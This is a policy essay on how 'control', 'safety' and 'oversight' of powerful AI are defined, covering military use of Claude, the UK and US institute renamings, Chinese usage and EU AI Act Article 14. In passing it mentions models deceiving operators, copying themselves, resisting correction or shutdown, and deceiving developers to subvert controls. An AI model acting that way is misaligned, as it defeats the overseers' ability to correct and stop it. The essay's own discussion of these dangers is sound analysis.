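# How public debate defines control, safety and oversight of powerful AI

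## What control, safety and oversight can mean

When people say how they want society to handle powerful AI, they usually talk about control, safety and oversight. Nearly all executives, politicians, defence officials and commentators say they favour all three. They agree less than they appear to, because each word has several meanings and speakers seldom say which one they intend. This ambiguity matters mainly because the words are also used in statutes, contracts and the names of government agencies, where somebody has to act on them.

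*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using systems from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, nevertheless kept using Claude during the strikes on Iran that followed. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Claude ran inside Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, where it helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Claude had become too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

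Asking whether Claude was under control when the military used it raises four separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. The first is whether anyone could switch the model off and still do the work that had come to depend on it. The second is whether a particular person had the power to give that order, and enough information and time to know when to give it. The third is whether Anthropic, the commanders, the President or a court had the right to decide what the military used Claude for. The fourth is whether people were still directing the larger course of events or had begun to follow the software.

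### Four meanings of control

Technical control means that people can monitor, correct, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to do so. Authority over use is the right to decide which purposes a system may serve. The system's maker, its customer, the state and the law can each claim that right. Control of the future is people's power to direct their own societies, which they might want to keep even where AI systems make better decisions.

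In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical from institutional control. They argue that the debate has concentrated on the machine and neglected the person who must stop it. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but ask who holds the off switch, who decides to use it and who is accountable if nobody does. In their view, organisations give control away rather than having AI take it from them, delegating repeatedly until nobody is in a position to refuse.

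They say a person has control only if that person can prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome, and must answer for failing to. Being able to warn, audit or publish a report is not enough. They put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can that outsider do if they disagree? What happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer contains a named person, a date, a number and a means of stopping that somebody has used or tested. They value an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" more than a description of a process.

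To make such answers possible, they propose recording every consequential decision with the name of the person responsible, giving a supervisor the power to halt certain actions, and publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They concede that none of the governance theory they draw on shows these measures would work. The distinction holds even if the measures fail, because a working off-switch protects nobody if no one has the authority to use it.

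The Central Command case shows that control also requires a fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may retain the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Demonstrating that the off-switch works does not show whether such a fallback exists.

Disputes about authority over use can arise even when nobody doubts that the model follows instructions. The Pentagon wanted terms that permitted "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Better monitoring of the model would not have resolved the dispute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes it as a conflict over whether a private company may withhold its service from the state for uses that the state considers lawful.

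*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that writers who warn of losing control to AI often do not define control, and frequently take it to mean control over the AI itself. The paper instead defines control by what a person can achieve. Someone is in control if they set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. In the paper's example of a delivery company, the firm sets routes and schedules, while each driver decides how to drive the truck and hand over the parcels. A driver whose truck breaks down has lost control of the round, but a firm with spare trucks has not lost control of its deliveries.

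They apply the idea to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. One of their cases for groups is Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who, according to reports in 2025, consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. The danger they see is that people under time pressure defer to advice they cannot verify. Humanity as a whole has no commander and no agreed list of goals, so at that scale they expect people to lose control gradually through many local decisions to delegate, which are often reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls something close to this "passive" loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control. It distinguishes this from cases in which a system acts to defeat the measures that restrain it.

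Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes the "Tank Day" promotion that Starbucks Korea ran in May 2026 on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre. Seven people reportedly approved the promotion without raising the date, and an offensive slogan, allegedly produced by a generative AI tool, was added later without being submitted for approval. A term that covers both a marketing disaster and the end of human self-government can't be used by itself to rank risks, which is partly why official definitions add conditions about how severe and lasting the loss of control must be. The paper does show that the claim "humans remain in control" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they control.

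### What counts as safe

Engineers use the word "safety" in a fairly settled way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes as its benchmark the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. The typical concern is an accident. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies this to AI, defining safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals or surroundings.

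People who talk about AI use the word "safety" in at least four senses. A company that calls its chatbot safe may mean that the product does not harm its users, for instance by making them dependent on it, or only that it declines to produce objectionable content such as hate speech or sexual material. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk use the word to mean preventing mass death or very large damage, up to and including human extinction. Some officials now use it to mean protecting national security against hostile states and criminals. A chatbot can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another, since one that never produces obscene content might still help someone make a pathogen.

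*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) offers an explanation of how the word "safety" came to mean so many things. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional and repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The word later expanded horizontally to new kinds of conduct, such as shunning and online abuse among adults, and vertically to milder conduct, such as acts that were neither repeated nor intentional.

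Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to less severe harm. They start from safety science, which deals with unacceptable risks of harm to human health, property and the environment, and treated most other harms as peripheral. Horizontally, safety has come to include systemic injustice and existential risk. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety, while the European Network for AI Safety spoke of safeguarding humanity from "uncontrollable AI scenarios". Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped from death, injury and severe trauma to effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and some researchers now want a mental-health benchmark in the safety tests for language models.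 Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this expansion to the technology itself, since a conversational system that adapts to each user can do kinds of damage that a nuclear plant's control software could not.

They decline to say whether the widening of what "safety" means is progress. They credit it with pushing those who manage risk to look at more of AI's effects on people, and at how different risks combine. It also improves safety cases, which are structured arguments, long used in industries such as nuclear power, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to state which harms the argument covers and for whom. The drawbacks they list include disputes that have split the field over its proper scope, and the danger of overload. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit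 that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. A loose concept also invites "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as an improvement in safety.

The argument relies on well-chosen quotations rather than counts of usage over time. It also compares two different communities, not just two periods (a limitation acknowledged in a footnote), so part of the apparent creep may come from newcomers who brought their own meaning with them. It is easier to show that the word now has different meanings in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which terms appeared within fifteen words of "safety"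 more often than chance would predict in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The top term was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" (followed by "reliability") in American texts, and "stability" in Chinese texts, where a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. The American sample includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of the US government's vocabulary since then. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that when African governments raise safety concerns at all, they mostly mean disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs.

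Singhal starts from almost the same engineering definition of safety as Fearnley and Habli, but his complaint sounds like the opposite of theirs. He examines frontier safety frameworks, in which developers describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they would then apply. In engineering, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, and society judges what is tolerable. Under the frameworks, developers test a model against limits they wrote themselves. Singhal says this is closer to what computer scientists call security, which means enforcing the owner's policy. He compares it to a gun locked in a safe, which is secure, whereas a society is safe when people do not fire guns at each other. The two complaints are compatible because the list of harms that "safety" can name has grown, while what companies check under that name has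 often shrunk to the model alone.

### Overseeing a system and overseeing a company

Oversight has two meanings that speakers conflate. Human oversight means that a person supervises a particular AI system and can understand, override or stop it. External oversight means that a regulator, court, legislature or independent evaluator checks the organisation that builds or uses AI. An executive who promises "strong oversight" may mean that an employee will monitor the system, while listeners expect outside inspections.

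Research on human oversight mostly concerns people who watch a system while it runs, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier work: the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, command of their own faculties (which someone drunk or exhausted lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes that a system can have a "human in the loop", someone who must approve every decision, and still lack human oversight because that person only rubber-stamps the output. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from recent warfare in which officers approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified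 the target. Such approval is hard to reconcile with "meaningful human control", a proposed standard for weapons that requires people to keep real influence over the use of force.

External oversight also has weak and strong forms, and Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful test for telling them apart. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with employee-level access and the right to publish has none of these powers. Formal powers are also not enough if the supervisor doesn't use them. The Swiss regulator had broad authority over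 Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The two kinds of oversight are connected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes layers of oversight, with the person at the screen at the bottom, followed by management, the organisation, and then regulators and government. The person at the screen can hardly object to a deployment that the layers above have already approved, and regulators depend on someone below them to notice that something has gone wrong.

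### Framing and securitisation

The idea of framing helps in following disputes about such words. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Asked to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, 72 per cent chose the certain result when it was described as 200 people saved, but only 22 per cent did when the same result was described as 400 people dead. In talk about AI, "the model went rogue" is a frame because it presents the model as the cause and leaves out the people who trained it, connected it to tools and gave it a task, which is Singhal's objection to the phrase. What a frame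 leaves out can matter as much as what it stresses. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) studied 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018. It found that they blamed a handful of dominant companies for neglecting society's needs and prescribed a larger role for the state and the public, but were vague about how to stop vested interests from capturing the new arrangements. Entman also cautions that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

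Securitisation is a more drastic move, in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. The theory, which Guo and Zhang take from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, treats security as a status that people construct by arguing for it. As *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains, the argument succeeds only if the public, the legislature or another relevant audience accepts the threat and tolerates the extraordinary response, which it does more readily when it has no direct experience to weigh against the warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds securitising language in large AI companies' 2025 submissions to the US government for its AI Action Plan, and argues that it turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. People can securitise real dangers as well as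 invented ones.

### From a word to a decision

Definitions affect decisions most directly when they are written into statute. Guo and Zhang call "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act a legal trigger because the label brings the Act's documentation and certification requirements into effect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies on a definition of "critical safety incident". As Singhal reads it, the term covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

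Companies also define safety in their own policies, and California gives those definitions legal weight by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. The effect depends on how the frameworks are written. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework allowed its chief executive to override safety recommendations, so an override would still comply with the policy.

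A government can also change an agency's remit, as Britain did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime. Contract clauses can settle which party decides how an AI system is used, which is why the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over "all lawful use". Finally, a company can challenge a label in court, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when it sued the Defense Department for designating it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. Money, rivalry and events also influence all of these decisions, so the fact that a phrase came before a decision does not show that the phrase caused it.

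People in this debate have a stake in how its terms are defined. Developers gain when safety means staying within limits they wrote, and lose when outsiders set the level of risk. Appeals to national security can also help them. Amazon's 2025 submission told the government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served the nation's security. But a company's definitions can also lose it business. Anthropic lost federal and defence customers by refusing to drop its limits on military use, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), even as Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store. Defence officials want authority over use because a supplier with a veto could withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. For researchers, as Fearnley and Habli point out, what counts as "safety" helps determine whose work gets funding and whose expertise counts when governments write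 rules. Some critics think the industry benefits financially from vagueness. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that as long as "AI" can mean almost anything, speculative future systems attract investment and political protection, while attention shifts away from the harm that existing ones do.

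## How governments moved from "safety" to "security"

In November 2023 the British government hosted other governments and AI companies at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, and set up an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. The United States launched its own AI Safety Institute that month. By the middle of 2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is harder to establish whether the institutes' work also changed, and the answer differs between the two countries.

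### The summits

Even at the Bletchley summit, the UK government used "safety" in a narrow sense. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* said the meeting would focus on misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. It acknowledged misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation as risks, but left them to other international forums.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, objected to that choice during the summit. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, she asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking whose safety the governments meant. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson said Britain had tried to restrict the term to technical problems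 with future systems, whereas American policy also covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. The two governments therefore disagreed about what "safety" covered well before either dropped the term.

Later summits left "safety" out of their names. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the Paris summit as heavily focused on economic opportunity. In his speech there, Vice-President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions could paralyse an exceptionally promising technology. He also attacked European data-protection and online-content law. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. A few months later,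 G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety".

The change marked by Vance's speech began earlier. Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause but points out that it can't explain France, which was planning its "action" summit well before Trump won the 2024 election. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed such rules itself about eighteen months earlier. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus also points to lobbying, growing evidence that AI makes money, and competition with China.

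The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 put "safety" back in an official title, next to "security". The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

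### Britain's institute

Security was part of the British institute's job from the beginning. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and wrote that both safety and security were in scope. They planned four kinds of test:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help people commit cyber-crime, acquire weapons or run large disinformation campaigns.
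- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** whether a model's safeguards hold against a determined attacker.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, would work on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.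 In the same release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, so it was presenting security and commercial adoption as parts of one policy.

Kyle's explanations of the institute's new name are hard to reconcile. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect of such a body, whose scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He added that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it. Ten days later, according to Hansard (2025), he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". In the press release, he said the institute's work "won't change".

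Kyle could fairly say that security had always been a priority, but his announcement removed a subject that the government had given the AI Safety Institute fifteen months earlier. The 2023 plan had listed bias and discrimination among the things the institute would test for. In a progress report written about eight months after it began work, the institute said that Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield was joining as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts.

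The institute's remit still included loss of control, though people who take "security" to mean only protection from spies and criminals may miss this. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

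There is less evidence about resources, because the press release promised a new team but gave no figures for staff or budget. The institute was already growing under its old name. According to the progress report, it had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By 2026 the AI Security Institute belonged to the Cabinet Office and described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would have suited it equally well under its old name.

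In practice, the move to security did change how much the public would learn. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said the government could not discuss those results publicly but would share them with allies. The 2023 plan had also allowed the institute to withhold findings, but it listed the public among those who would receive them where appropriate.

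### America's institute

The American institute started with a broader brief. Albergotti wrote in March 2024 that its mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replaced it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would stay secure to "our national security standards". He evidently objected to what he thought the previous administration had done in the name of security, not to security as a purpose.

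CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models and help industry write voluntary standards. Its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave the centre trade and foreign policy tasks. It would assess rival countries' AI systems and the state of international competition, look for backdoors in foreign models, work for American dominance of international standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

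| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | In the 2023 and 2025 remits | Nuclear weapons in the old mandate; chemical weapons, biosecurity and cybersecurity in the 2025 remit |
| Loss of control | In the 2023 and 2025 remits | Not named in 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped in 2025 | Not named in 2025 |
| Privacy | In the 2023 plan; not mentioned in 2025 | In the old mandate; not mentioned in 2025 |
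| Workforce skills | In neither remit | In the old mandate; not mentioned in 2025 |
| Crime | Cyber-crime in 2023; fraud, child sexual abuse and a dedicated team added in 2025 | Not named in 2025 |
| Foreign models | Testing regardless of origin, made explicit in 2025 | Assessment of rivals' systems, listed in 2025 |
| Foreign regulation | In neither remit | Resisting it, listed in 2025 |
| Power to block a release | None before or after | None in 2025; agreements remain voluntary |

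Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The center's remit partly supports both views. MacKenzie is right that testing for dangerous capabilities survived. But the center now also defends American companies against foreign regulators, which can conflict with its job of testing those companies' products when a test produces an embarrassing result.

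The centre's funding did not match its tasks. Congress gave it $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's actual funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a government loan. It estimated that even a minimal centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compared the $10 million with the British institute's budget, which is about eight times as large.

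Larger changes to the American centre came in 2026, without any new statement of its purpose. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had at about that time invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President might bring the centre more prominence and money.

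The centre also stopped publishing its test results. In June 2026 a Republican senator, Ted Budd, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that somebody had directed it to stop. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) noted that the reports came soon after a presidential order that had given AI security tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. By November the Associated Press was describing the halt as a fact. The centre still issues guidance on how to run tests, which is useful to specialists but doesn't show which models did badly. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone with a task.

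Some members of Congress wanted a stronger centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He told FedScoop in July that "the loss of control at OpenAI" and the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. Lutnick had not mentioned loss of control when he set out that mission thirteen months earlier.

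By November CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he said of AI that "it's not artificial, it's genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, reports that Trump announced the term "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he ordered the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The federal government now uses nearly the same word for every AI product it buys, which will make warnings about the hypothetical kind harder to follow in official documents.

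### Bias as a political charge

The word "bias" stayed in American policy after it left the institute's remit, but its meaning changed. President Biden's executive order on AI had covered civil rights and labour disruption as well as biosecurity, as Wang notes, and there bias meant that an automated system treated some groups of people unfairly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order entitled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises as preventing the government from using models that "include ideological biases or social agendas". The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but it does not stop companies from selling different models to other customers.

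Kraus connects the order to a belief, held by some Republicans, that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz had accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around race and gender. The administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies follow. Kraus concedes that people sometimes use "AI safety" to cover those subjects, but he worries that the administration will come to distrust any discussion of AI risk that touches on them, even briefly.

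Some people in the field had expected this. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI told Albergotti about a worry that a broad definition of safety would mix content moderation with the prevention of bioweapons and lead conservatives to see all of it as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and critic of content moderation, was already making a similar complaint, calling the mixing of extinction risk with the ethnic diversity of generated pictures a "purposeful confusion of terms".

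The two governments ended up with opposite policies on who should judge bias. Kyle said that government scientists should not decide what counts as bias, but Trump's order requires federal agencies to do so before they buy a model.

### Whether a narrower remit works better

Wang objects to a narrow definition because the harms it leaves out are already happening. Catastrophic-risk policy focuses on malicious users and extraordinary failures, but a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women does harm while working normally. Such systems were in use long before ChatGPT. Wang compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for audits and protection against discrimination, with a 2024 California bill meant to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. On this view, the definition of safety determines which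 victims governments look for, and people who already face discrimination have the most to lose when governments narrow it.

Those who want a narrower term reply that different problems need different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti that he wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommended naming the specific concern, so that anyone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Albergotti adds that an agency that tries to cover every effect of AI will expose its work on weapons to disputes about diversity. Nelson disputes the history behind this argument. She says the early work on safe algorithms was always broad, and the people who want a narrow term are the ones changing it.

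The argument for dividing the work is good as long as someone else does the other half. Kyle told the Commons committee that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. Neither is an obvious substitute for a public body that has access to frontier models and tests them for bias. The American government named no successor in its June 2025 statement, and the following month it also recommended deleting several of the neglected subjects from NIST's guidance.

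A narrow remit does not guarantee that a body will cover its subjects well. The American centre had a narrower list of risks than before, but it had no permanent head, no published findings and, by the IFP's estimate, too little money. Britain's experience gives more support to a narrow remit, but its institute also had several times the American centre's budget, so its results would not show that the narrower remit helped.

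### One Chinese word for both

English-speaking governments could signal a change by replacing "safety" with "security". Chinese officials can hardly do the same, because *anquan* means both. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a malfunctioning model, a cyber-attack, public disorder or all of these, and a translator has to choose between the two English words. Guo and Zhang found that *anquan* was the only term in their Chinese texts that directly linked technical words such as "model" and "algorithm" to political ones such as "society" and "governance".

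Chinese policy texts often pair *anquan* with *kekong*, or "controllable", which is also ambiguous. China's National Security Law of 2015 calls for core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be secure and controllable. There the concern is the country's command of the technology it depends on, a form of authority over use. In 2019 a government expert committee used the same pair of words as the heading of one of its principles for AI governance. The principle calls for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and eventually open to audit and supervision. This meaning is much closer to technical control. A model could be controllable in the committee's sense but not in the law's if it ran on chips that a foreign government could withhold.

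Guo and Zhang tried to measure such differences with their count of the words found near "safety". Their collection includes the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though they name only examples and do not list the whole of it. As a program moved a fifteen-word window along each text, they scored every pair of terms by its normalised pointwise mutual information:

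$$NPMI(x,y) = \frac{\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither ever appears without the other.

| Texts | Word and number of appearances | Closest terms, with scores |
|---|---|---|
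| European Union | "safety", 154 | health 0.517, security 0.319 |
| United States | "safety", 26 | robustness 0.383, reliability 0.342 |
| China | *anquan*, 196 | stability 0.242, evaluation 0.226, rights and interests 0.225 |

They conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, like a medical device; the United States treats it as an engineering system to make reliable; and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The interpretation of the EU's approach is the best supported, since the word "health" appears 83 times in the EU texts.

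The American result is much weaker than it looks from its score. If the window advances one word at a time, a term that appears once will fall into fifteen windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into fifteen, and fourteen of the "robustness" windows also contain "safety". So the two terms that supposedly characterise the American idea of safety seem to have appeared only once each, near the word "safety", in a collection that includes the revoked Biden order. The Chinese result for "stability" is stronger, since the same arithmetic gives about nine appearances.

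Translation alone could also account for some of the contrast between health and stability. *Anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", and the Chinese count includes every sense of the word, while the English counts cover only "safety". Guo and Zhang also pool three years of texts, so their figures compare governments with one another but cannot show whether any government changed its vocabulary over time.

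They also go beyond their evidence in suggesting that these differences make international coordination almost impossible. Kraus reports that several countries' institutes kept testing models together for threats after Britain and the United States renamed theirs, and that Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI. Officials who define "safety" differently can still agree to check whether a particular model helps people make a pathogen.

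## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight largely as a product feature. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article is far more specific than the usual political promise to keep humans in charge, but an employer could arguably satisfy most of it and still let software choose whom to interview.

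### What the law requires

Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, access to essential services, policing, border control and the courts. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A company that uses AI to write advertisements has no duties under Article 14.

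The Act divides the work between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must choose oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

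- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene while it runs, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

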